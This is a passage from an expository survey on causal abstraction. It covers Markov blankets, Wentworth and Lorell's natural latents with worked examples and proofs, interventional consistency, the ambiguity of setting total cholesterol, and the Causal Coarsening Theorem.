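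In his reply, *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) objects to the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets and appeals to instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal descriptions. Instrumentalism answers the charge of mistaking the model for the world. But as Bruineberg and colleagues had already argued, it also weakens the claim that made blankets interesting to philosophers, because a useful model does not by itself establish where a mind ends. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning against moving from one interpretation to the other, but prefer a continuum to a sharp division. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argues that Friston blankets would not serve their intended purpose even if one accepted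 them.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) is the commentary that most directly addresses the contrast between observing and intervening. It argues that the loose definition of Friston blankets obscures this contrast, and that an agent needs a causal representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions have caused. A chain of three variables supports the first point. If an external variable affects a blanket variable, which affects an internal one, the blanket variable is sensory. With both arrows reversed it would be active, yet the joint distribution could be exactly the same. Friston could tell the two cases apart in his simulation because he had written the equations, but a biologist with only recordings of an undisturbed cell may have to intervene to do so.

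## Natural latents and what mediation and redundancy guarantee

A Markov blanket consists of recorded variables, but people also explain their observations with unrecorded variables, called latents, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas. Two people can make the same predictions with quite different latents, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one latent must still be a function of the other. They have in mind, for example, the latents used by a human and an AI system, or by an old scientific theory and its successor.

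### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observables. A latent Λ mediates between them if it screens off one from the other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

Λ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is a latent that both mediates and is redundant.

Suppose a shop sells mugs in boxes of two. The mugs in a box share a colour, which is equally likely to be red, blue or green, and each mug independently has one of four equally likely patterns. X₁ is the colour and pattern of the first mug, and X₂ is the colour and pattern of the second. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either mug, and once we know it, seeing the first mug doesn't help us predict anything more about the second.

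Real latents seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. The mediation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one perfect mediation would give. With two observables, it equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information they still share given the latent. The redundancy condition holds to within ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average entropy left in Λ once we know Xᵢ.

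| Latent for a box of mugs | Mediation error | Redundancy error (the larger of the two) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 0 |
| Red or not red | 0.67 bits | 0 |
| Colour and the first mug's pattern | 0 | 2 bits |
| Nothing | 1.58 bits | 0 |

"Red or not red" omits something the mugs have in common, while the third latent includes something they don't.

### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

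The central theorem says that if Λ mediates and R is redundant, then R is a function of Λ. For two observables, the proof is short. Fix a value λ. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these equal R, so

P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. R therefore has a single possible value given λ, which means that Λ determines it.

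The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

This holds because the uncertainty about R given Λ has two parts, the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(R | X₁). The part that X₁ would remove comes either from information X₁ shares with X₂ beyond Λ, which the mediation error limits, or from uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known, which is at most H(R | X₂).

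Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. R is the median of the first batch, which is 1 if at least half the flips are heads and 0 otherwise. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

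If we count an error of 0.058 bits for each observable, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the first batch's error as zero lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual error is about 0.041 bits, which is below the bound because knowing the bias is a little better than estimating it from a second batch.

An error of this size is small in practice, since the medians of the two batches differ only about 1.8% of the time. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether near-zero conditional entropy always lets one guess the value reliably. It does, because the best guess's probability of error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. However, a reliable guess doesn't guarantee near-zero conditional entropy, because rare errors can add many bits if the latent has an enormous number of values.

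Neither variable in Carol's example is a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of these remain when we know the median, so the median does not fully mediate between them. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips reveals it.

### From the theorem to translation

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant variable, since it is a mediator, and is therefore the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels, as when one person names the colours of the mugs and another gives each colour a number.

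Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same distribution to X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" part is the minimality result. For the "only if" part, X₁ is itself a mediator because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it, so the two are independent. Bob may therefore use X₁ as his latent, and Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He may also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

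The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is everything about the first mug, he can work out Alice's colour, but she cannot work out his pattern. The "only if" part also depends on requiring translation to work for every possible Bob, including one who just memorises an observable. Two people who both use a coin's exact bias as their latent can translate, even though the bias is not a natural latent. The theorem therefore shows which latents are guaranteed to translate when one knows nothing about the other agent beyond the shared assumptions. Many other latents may translate in practice.

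### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. For the mugs, the constraint is that their colours match. If a natural latent exists, it is the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂ and also of X₂ for predicting X₁, so one can look for it by constructing both statistics and checking whether they always agree. For Carol's batches, the statistics are the two counts of heads, which seldom agree. The two-state device described earlier passes this test because its past and its future both reveal its present state.

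The barometer and the storm do not meet this condition. Every combination of reading and weather can occur, so the only constraint between them is trivial, yet they are not independent. Air pressure mediates between them, but the reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the pressure and the storm leaves 0.70. If the observables are instead two groups of nine barometers with independent errors, either group leaves only about 0.005 bits, so pressure is very nearly a natural latent. Forcing all the needles down would still not change the pressure.

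Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so all such chunks give nearly the same estimate. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the detailed states of chunks that are far enough apart should be approximately independent given the temperature. Temperature should therefore be an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and do not calculate the errors.

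They also expect that, for any process that conserves one part of its state over some period and thoroughly scrambles the rest, the conserved part will be an approximate natural latent between the initial and later states.

The quality of the approximation depends on how one divides the data into observables. A single roll of a die provides little information about its bias, and the error bounds grow with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

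### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into observables in the same way. Suppose Bob instead takes the colours of both mugs as X₁ and their patterns as X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent, so his natural latent is empty and does not include the colour.

Bob's latent must also account for everything the observables have in common. If he distinguishes only red mugs from the others, he hasn't explained why a blue mug always comes with another blue one, and Alice's latent, colour, is not a function of his.

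The assumption that the agents agree exactly on the distribution of the observables is the most fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel whose input is a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to a fault that makes the output unrelated noise. Bob assigns the same two probabilities the other way around. Alice can use the whole input as a natural latent, and Bob can use an empty one, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit. The divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet their latents differ by a million bits. No bound that depends only on the divergence and the naturality errors can rule out this difference.

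A commenter on the post doubts that this is a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a complex system. This is a reasonable defence of Alice and Bob, who hold opposite beliefs about the channel, but it does not help someone who wants to use a small divergence as evidence that two agents share concepts. The commenter also suggests a distance measure that takes interventions into account.

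The post considers several repairs, including a different measure of closeness and a theory built around one true distribution. The most developed repair constructs the latent by resampling, drawing a fresh value for each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in what they contain. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel. The general bound for this construction grows with the number of observables, and the post calls it "mediocre". A theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* gives conditions under which a latent that is natural over a mixture is also natural over the mixture's components.

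### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Earlier versions of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition. Each observable had to give as much information about Λ as both together, but neither had to determine it. In symbols, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) had to be close to zero. A latent that mediates and meets this condition is called a stochastic natural latent. If it mediates and meets the stricter condition used so far, it is a deterministic natural latent. Adding independent noise to a stochastic natural latent gives another one.

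A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example. Suppose the temperature determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples, and both change at about the same threshold. You can learn roughly as much about the temperature from the mirror as from the mirror and your skin together, but you can't learn the exact temperature from either. The temperature is therefore an approximate stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above or below the threshold is a deterministic one.

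Stochastic latents translate less well. According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, they guarantee only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, so Bob may be unable to compute its value. In the post that accompanies *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say that the stochastic version left an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in their previous paper.

We would lose little by switching to deterministic latents if every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. This holds when the stochastic latent satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that it also holds in the approximate case, with errors at most about nine times as large, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof that they could not repair.

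Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, presents a new proof. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic latent D such that

I(X₁; X₂ | D) + H(D | X₁) + H(D | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)],

where C is the same constant in every case. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. Comments on the post report improvements to 698 and then 96, and also a proof that C cannot be lower than about 1.948. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the best value is around 2.

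Lorell developed the proof with help from large language models and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, but he does not give a version in ordinary prose. The main remaining risk with such a proof is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. One commenter had already formalised the conjecture independently and reports that the proof also establishes that version. The result is therefore well supported, though the proof does not yet offer much insight into why it holds.

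The theorem limits only the total error. A stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, is false. A commenter posted a counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5. It uses a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, which share 0.531 bits of information. A stochastic latent that reveals the original bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. An empty latent has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits, and any other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. Allowing slightly more mediation error makes the empty latent acceptable.

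Even with C = 96, the theorem gives no useful bound for Carol's coin. Each batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the other batch provides, so the bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits, but an empty latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. In general, the current bound is informative only when the stochastic error is less than 1/96 of the information the observables share.

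## The requirement that interventions commute with the summary

All the criteria so far, including mediation and redundancy, apply to a single joint distribution. Interventional consistency instead compares two causal models of the same system, one of the micro-variables and one of the summaries. Two maps connect the models. The map τ takes each micro-state to its summary, and the map ω takes each intervention on the micro-variables to an intervention on the summaries. The models are consistent if, for every intervention i that the modeller allows,

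τ(P(micro-state | do(i))) = P(summary | do(ω(i))).

Applying τ to a distribution means adding up the probabilities of all micro-states that share a summary. The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarising, while the right side is the result of translating the intervention and then running the summary model.

One can picture the requirement as a square, with the detailed intervention at the bottom left and the summarised outcome at the top right. One path runs along the bottom through the detailed model and then up through τ. The other runs up through ω and then along the top through the summary model. The square commutes if both paths lead to the same distribution.

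### A small model that passes

Suppose a chain spends W₁ on advertising in one town and W₂ in another. The sales of its two shops are

Z₁ = 3W₁ + W₂ + F₁ and Z₂ = 2W₂ + F₂,

where F₁ and F₂ are noise. The summaries are average spending and average sales. If the chain spends 4 in the first town and nothing in the second, the shops sell 12 and 0, leaving out the noise. If it spends everything in the second town, they sell 4 and 8, and if it splits the money evenly, they sell 8 and 4. Average sales are 6 in every case. A summary model in which average sales equal three times average spending, plus the average noise, also gives 6, so the square commutes.

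Interventions commute with averaging here because a unit of advertising adds 3 to total sales wherever the chain spends it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* proves the general result. With n causes and m effects, if a unit of any cause adds a to the total of the effects, the averages have a consistent model with slope an/m. (The paper prints a/m, but Beckers and Halpern (2018) give the correct slope in *Abstracting Causal Models*.) If the second town's advertising added only 1 to the second shop's sales instead of 2, average sales would be 6 or 4 depending on where the chain spent the money, and no slope would fit both.

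The result also depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Setting W₁ to 4 and leaving W₂ alone does not fix average spending, because W₂ still varies. No intervention on the averages has the same effect, so the modeller must exclude this intervention on W₁.

The same paper proves that one can drop a variable if nobody intervenes on it and the model has no feedback loops. Dropping air pressure from the barometer model leaves the reading and the storm with correlated noise but no arrow between them. This smaller model still correctly gives a storm a probability of 0.64 after a low reading and 0.4 under do(reading = low). A model in which the reading causes storms can fit the same joint distribution, but it fails because it gives 0.64 in both cases. The test is aimed at ambiguity, so a confounded summary can pass if the summary model represents the confounding correctly.

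### Exact transformations

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* calls the summary model an exact transformation of the detailed one if the equation holds for every allowed intervention and ω meets two conditions. Every intervention on the summaries must be the translation of at least one detailed intervention, so that it can be carried out. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention consists of another plus some further settings, the same must be true of their translations.

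An example from the paper shows why ω must preserve the order of interventions. X₁ varies at random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and X₃ is their sum plus noise. The summaries are X₁ + X₂ and X₃. Without intervention, X₁ + X₂ is always 0, but setting X₂ to 0 makes it vary with X₁. If any ω were allowed, a modeller could translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0", and "set X₂ to 0" as "do nothing". With a suitable summary model, all the distributions would match, but the model would represent an undisturbed system as disturbed and vice versa. Preserving order rules this out. Doing nothing is part of every intervention, so its translation must be part of every intervention on the summaries, and only doing nothing meets that condition.

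Exact transformations can also summarise a process over time. Suppose two shops each set today's price at half of the other's price yesterday plus a fixed cost of their own. Each price depends only on earlier prices, so the detailed model has no loops. If we keep only the prices the shops eventually settle at, each price depends on the other, so the summary model has a loop. The summary is still exact for interventions that fix a price permanently. For example, holding one shop's price at 4 makes the other's settle at 2 plus its cost in both models.

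### Ruling out unrelated models

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations can relate models with nothing in common. If two deterministic models each have only one noise setting with positive probability, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, then only one state can occur in each model. The equation holds if τ maps every state of one model to the one state that can occur in the other. The same works in reverse, so a model of a thermostat and a model of an election could each be an exact transformation of the other.

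To fix this, they require a match for every distribution of the noise, not just one. They prove that this holds exactly when each noise setting of the detailed model can be paired with a noise setting of the summary model so that both routes give the same outcome. The routes must therefore agree case by case, not just in distribution. A summary model that meets this condition also answers counterfactual questions correctly, as long as they involve only allowed interventions.

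This still leaves too much freedom in the choice of ω. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model but is unconnected to it in another. The first model allows only interventions on the switch, and the second allows only interventions that put the switch and the lamp in the same position. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω map "turn the switch on" to "turn the switch and the lamp on". The square commutes in both directions, even though the switch affects the lamp only in the first model.

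Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. They take all the micro-states compatible with a detailed intervention and summarise each of them. If the resulting summaries are exactly the states compatible with some intervention on the summaries, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise the detailed intervention has no translation. For example, a summary might replace the votes of 33 people with their total. Fixing all 33 votes, 20 of them in favour, translates as "set the total to 20". Fixing a single vote in favour has no translation, because the total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

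*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also uses no separate ω. Its framework treats probabilities and the effects of interventions as basic instead of deriving them from structural equations, but it still requires that intervening and summarising commute, so this requirement does not depend on writing the models as equations.

With the derived ω, Beckers and Halpern define three increasingly strict relations:

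- A τ-abstraction requires the two routes to agree case by case for the allowed interventions. Every state of the summary model must also be the summary of some micro-state, which prevents the summary model from adding possibilities that the detailed model lacks.
- A strong abstraction no longer lets the modeller choose the allowed interventions. The summary model must support every intervention on its own variables, and the routes must agree for every detailed intervention that has a translation.
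- A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction that computes each summary variable from its own separate group of micro-variables. It may ignore any micro-variables left over.

Some reasonable summaries are τ-abstractions but not strong ones. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 black and white pixels, which they summarise by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. We therefore cannot set the upper count to 5,000 and leave the left count free to take any value, although we can set both counts together.

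Another example summarises an object's mass, height and velocity by its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, both energies can still take any value, so the derived ω maps this intervention to no intervention on the energies. But changing the mass while height and velocity stay the same changes both energies. The summary meets the requirement only if the modeller excludes such interventions and allows, for instance, only those that set all three variables.

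Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful relation in practice. It suits neural networks, where a summary variable may correspond to a group of neurons and researchers can test the equation with interchange interventions. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction that meets a few minor conditions is constructive.

### What it means to set total cholesterol

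Total cholesterol, the ambiguous summary introduced at the start, fails even the weakest of these definitions. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines describe a hypothetical population in which each person's level of protective high-density lipoprotein (HDL) is high or low, and so, independently, is their level of harmful low-density lipoprotein (LDL). Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high. The last column of the table gives a variant in which the risk depends only on the total.

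| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease | Risk in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The overall risk in the original population is 0.48. Setting the total to medium can lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on how it is done. Both interventions translate to do(total = medium), but a summary model can assign only one distribution to do(total = medium), so no summary model can make the square commute.

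A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. A trial of a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL might find a risk of 0.1, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report one such figure without a warning. They prefer to report the whole range, and they also mention putting a prior probability on the underlying levels or answering "can't tell".

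Methods that infer causes from observational data can go wrong too. Suppose that HDL also causes one disease and LDL causes another. The diseases are independent of each other, but each correlates with total cholesterol. This pattern would be expected if the total were a common effect of the diseases, just as the alarm was a common effect of movement and electrical surges. A researcher whose method assumes unambiguous interventions would therefore conclude that changing the total affects neither disease. But changing the total by raising HDL increases the risk of the first disease from 0.2 to 0.9.

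In the variant, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 0.3 however one sets it. The effect on the other disease, which HDL causes, still depends on how one sets the total, so whether a summary is ambiguous can depend on the outcome.

The variant also violates faithfulness, because it has an independence that its causal graph does not imply. Both lipoproteins affect heart disease, but given the total, the risk does not depend on the level of either one. This holds only because two of the risks are equal. Merging micro-states without ambiguity requires such equalities, so Spirtes and Scheines modify the faithfulness assumption to allow for them.

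### Why the method should not matter

The case for interventional consistency is that people who act on a summary seldom choose the micro-state they bring about, and often do not know what it is. Someone who turns up the heating does not decide how fast each molecule moves. If the effect of a higher temperature depended on such details, a model that contained only temperature could not predict what turning up the heating would do.

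*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* makes this argument for a gas. When the square commutes, we can work out how heating the gas will affect its pressure, and then consider further interventions, without calculating the motion of every particle. The paper concludes that we can then treat temperature and pressure as causes in their own right, and that claims such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only when the square commutes.

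The argument is convincing when the person acting neither controls nor knows the micro-realization, because consistency is then the only guarantee that the predicted effect will follow. But the claim about meaning goes too far, because "Setting the total to medium gives a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8" is a meaningful answer, and a useful one if the alternative carries a risk of 0.9. People also often know something about how an intervention will come about, even if they do not know the exact micro-state. We could therefore relax the requirement either by tolerating some disagreement between the routes or by specifying how people will carry out the intervention.

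### Measuring the disagreement

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a summary model is from passing. They need a distance between states of the summary model, which the user chooses according to which mistakes matter. For each allowed intervention, they compare the outcomes of the two routes under the same noise and average the distance over the noise settings. The abstraction error is this average for the worst intervention:

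error = max over i of the average over u of d(τ(M(u, i)), M′(u′, ω(i))).

Here M and M′ give the outcomes of the detailed and summary models, u is a noise setting of the detailed model, and u′ is its counterpart in the summary model. The noise settings are paired to minimize the error. The error is zero exactly when the summary model is a τ-abstraction under a version of the definition that compares distributions.

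In the version of the advertising model that failed, money spent in the second town adds less to sales. If the chain always spends a total of 4 and the summary model has a slope of 2.5, the summary model predicts average sales of 5, while the detailed model gives anything from 4 to 6 depending on how the chain divides the money. If the distance is the difference in average sales, the abstraction error is 1.

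The worst case is often one that nobody would bring about. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan warms the air fairly evenly, so a model of room temperature need not cover such extremes. They therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out an intervention on the summary. The expected advertising error falls to 0.5 if every division of the money is equally likely, and to zero if the chain always divides it evenly.

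The error is the average distance between the prediction and the outcome, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. When every division is equally likely, the summary model's prediction of 5 is right on average, but the error is still 0.5. This measure suits users who care about individual outcomes. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that measures how often the distance reaches a threshold, for users who worry mainly about large mistakes.

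The main example Beckers and colleagues use is a model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from grids of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues wanted summaries of wind and temperature such that setting the wind summary would have the same effect on the temperature summary, whichever detailed wind pattern produced it. One of the temperature states they found matched El Niño, an unusual warming of part of the Pacific. The summary model only approximated the detailed outcomes, which Beckers and colleagues argue is normal in science. The interventions in this example are hypothetical, since nobody can set the winds over the Pacific.

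### When merged interventions have different effects

Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Under this condition, two detailed interventions may share a summary only if they have the same effects on the other summaries. The formal version requires this to hold for every noise setting, which is stricter than requiring the same distribution of effects.

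Their insurance example illustrates the difference. Plans A and C each lead to 90% of claims being approved, and plan B to 10%. Separate noise terms determine what would happen to a claim under each plan. A and C belong to the same causal class because they produce the same distribution of outcomes. But if the noise terms are independent, 18% of claims would be approved under one of these two plans and denied under the other. Merging A and C would therefore violate the formal condition, even though the overall approval rate would remain unambiguous.

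A data scientist in the example instead merges A and B because both are cheap. This violation is more serious, since the approval rate after do(plan = cheap) could be 90% or 10%, depending on which plan is used. Xia and Bareinboim handle it with a projected abstraction, which divides the plan into the part the summary keeps (its price) and the part it loses (which of the cheap plans it is). The lost part becomes noise in the summary model. When somebody sets the price to cheap, the model draws a plan from the usual mix of cheap plans, given the plan's causes. This is one choice of natural micro-realization.

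The only cause of the plan here is the company that sells it. At the first company, 40% of customers have plan A and 10% have plan B, so a cheap plan is A four times out of five. Setting the price to cheap then gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells A and B in the opposite proportions, and its rate is 0.26. The companies are equally common, so the overall rate is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.596, because its calculation gives the companies weights of 0.7 and 0.3.)

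Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about the summaries, as long as setting a summary means drawing from this mix. However, the summary model needs a more complicated causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The summary model also needs a direct arrow from company to approval, because the company determines which cheap plan a customer is likely to get. A modeller who kept the old graph would wrongly expect cheap plans to have the same approval rate at both companies.

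They tested the need for such arrows with coloured images of handwritten digits, which they summarised only as light or dark. They estimated how setting this summary would affect a label for the image's colour, given the digit. A neural model that used the old graph did not learn the correct answer even with more data. A model with the added arrow had an error that kept falling and was lower than that of a model that worked with the full images.

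For Spirtes and Scheines's original population, the method gives a heart disease risk of 0.61 under do(total = medium). This is correct for a programme that brings people to a medium total with the same mix of HDL and LDL as people who already have one, but wrong for a drug that always produces high HDL and low LDL, which would give a risk of 0.1. The summary model contains only the total, so it gives the same risk for both.

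## When independence given a summary carries over to interventions

Checking interventional consistency directly requires a causal model or experiments. Under some conditions, however, an observational criterion implies interventional consistency, so records of the undisturbed system are enough to establish it.

### Screening off without confounding

Suppose that nothing confounds X and Y, so that P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) for every micro-state x that occurs. Suppose also that S screens off X from Y. Then, for every x whose summary is s,

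P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) = P(y | s).

The first equality holds because there is no confounding, and the second because S screens off X from Y. This answers all three opening questions. S is unambiguous because the result depends on x only through s. Setting S gives the same result as observing it, whichever micro-state realizes it. The observational and causal classes coincide, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that works for both prediction and control.

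Standard collections of labelled images meet the no-confounding condition. Chalupka and colleagues point out that people assigned the labels by looking at the images, so the data already come from something like an experiment.

The lemma covers only micro-states that occur, because P(y | x) is undefined for the others. Suppose one knob turns two dials, so they always agree, but only the first dial controls a lamp. The second dial's position is then a sufficient statistic of the two positions for predicting the lamp. But if someone disconnects the dials and sets the first to "off" and the second to "on", the lamp stays dark, although the second dial's position predicts that it will be lit.

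If a recorded variable Z confounds X and Y, S must screen off X from Y at each value of Z, so that P(y | x, z) = P(y | s, z). Then

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(y | s, z) · P(z),

which is again the same for every x whose summary is s. The summary is therefore unambiguous. The confounder can still make P(y | s) differ from P(y | do(s)), but the formula corrects for this.

Screening off without conditioning on Z would not be enough. Suppose Z is the severity of a disease, and half of all patients have a severe case. Drug A saves 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, while drug B saves 70% and 30%. If 75% of the patients on drug A are severe cases, compared with 25% of those on drug B, then 60% survive on either drug. Merging the two drugs therefore loses no information about survival if severity is ignored. But giving everyone drug A would save 70% of patients, while giving everyone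 drug B would save 50%.

With a confounder, every micro-state must also occur at every value of Z. The example with the coins and bars does not meet this condition, even if somebody records the coins. An image has a vertical bar only if the vertical coin landed heads, so we can't learn from the records how an image with a vertical bar affects behaviour after tails, and we know the answer only because we wrote the model.

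A network of summaries needs the condition at every arrow. Take a model in which diet affects total cholesterol, which in turn affects heart disease, and summarise each diet by the distribution of the total that it produces. This summary screens off the diet from the total, so the first arrow passes. The second arrow does not, because total cholesterol is ambiguous. The problem then spreads to the summary of the diets, since two diets that produce the same total can affect the heart differently. If both arrows passed and nothing were confounded, one could multiply the probabilities along them:

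P(total, disease | do(diet)) = P(total | diet summary) · P(disease | total).

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The confounder is often hidden, so nobody can check screening off at each of its values. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt study this case in a setting where a detailed input X affects a detailed output Y, and a hidden variable H may affect both. All three variables have finitely many values.

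Their Causal Coarsening Theorem concerns all models of this shape that share an observational partition (a division of the micro-states of X into observational classes). According to the theorem, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one in almost all of these models, so micro-states that predict the same distribution of Y when observed also produce the same distribution when set. "Almost all" means all except a set of volume zero in the space of possible probabilities. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues extend the claim to the micro-states of Y, grouping together those that are equally likely after every x.

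If the theorem applies, a sufficient statistic of X stays unambiguous under intervention, despite the hidden confounder. But a minimal sufficient statistic may no longer be minimal, because some of its distinctions may reflect only the confounder. In the two-coin example, the vertical bar has no effect, so the images fall into four observational classes but only two causal ones.

The theorem does not imply that P(y | s) equals P(y | do(s)). Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that is either all black or all white and shares a hidden cause with the behaviour. The two images generally form separate classes whether one observes them or sets them, so the partitions agree. The probability of the behaviour can still differ between observing a black image and setting the image to black.

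The proof starts with two micro-states that have different effects. It holds fixed the distribution of H and the way X and H affect Y, and varies only P(x | h), the probability of each micro-state given the hidden variable. Y has the same distribution given either micro-state only if these probabilities solve a polynomial equation. Because some probabilities don't solve it, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, so the solutions form a set of volume zero. For drugs A and B, the equation holds only if the share of severe cases is exactly 50 percentage points higher among patients on drug A. With any other difference, survival rates would differ between the two groups of patients.

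This argument shows that micro-states with different effects rarely look alike. The theorem requires the converse, that micro-states that look alike rarely have different effects, and the last step of the proof does not show this. Once we fix the observational partition, the equation holds by assumption, so it cannot rule anything out.

The two drugs provide a counterexample. If the shares of severe cases stay at 75% and 25%, three of the four survival rates can vary freely within limits, and the equation that makes the drugs look alike then determines the fourth. The drugs have the same effect only if severe cases on drug A survive exactly as often as mild cases on drug B. Almost every such model therefore puts the drugs in one observational class but in different causal classes, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. Later statements of the theorem add a technical assumption about the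 confounding.

In practice, we need a reason to expect exact agreement before we infer equal effects from equal predictions. Suppose a neuron does not respond to the position of a bar in an image, and the position is also unrelated to any confounder. Then all positions belong to the same observational class and the same causal class. If we think such indifference is common and exact cancellation is rare, we can make the inference. Faithfulness rests on the same reasoning, and Chalupka and colleagues note that the theorem is closely related to it. On this assumption, sufficiency usually carries over to interventions, but minimality often does not.

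### Saving experiments

The theorem's main practical use is to reduce the number of experiments. An experimenter learns the observational classes from existing records, tests one micro-state from each class, and merges the classes whose representatives have the same effect. There are about 10³⁰ black and white images of 10 × 10 pixels, but the two-coin example requires testing only four, one from each observational class. The four classes then merge into two causal classes. Since the inference can fail, it would be prudent to test a few more images from each class.

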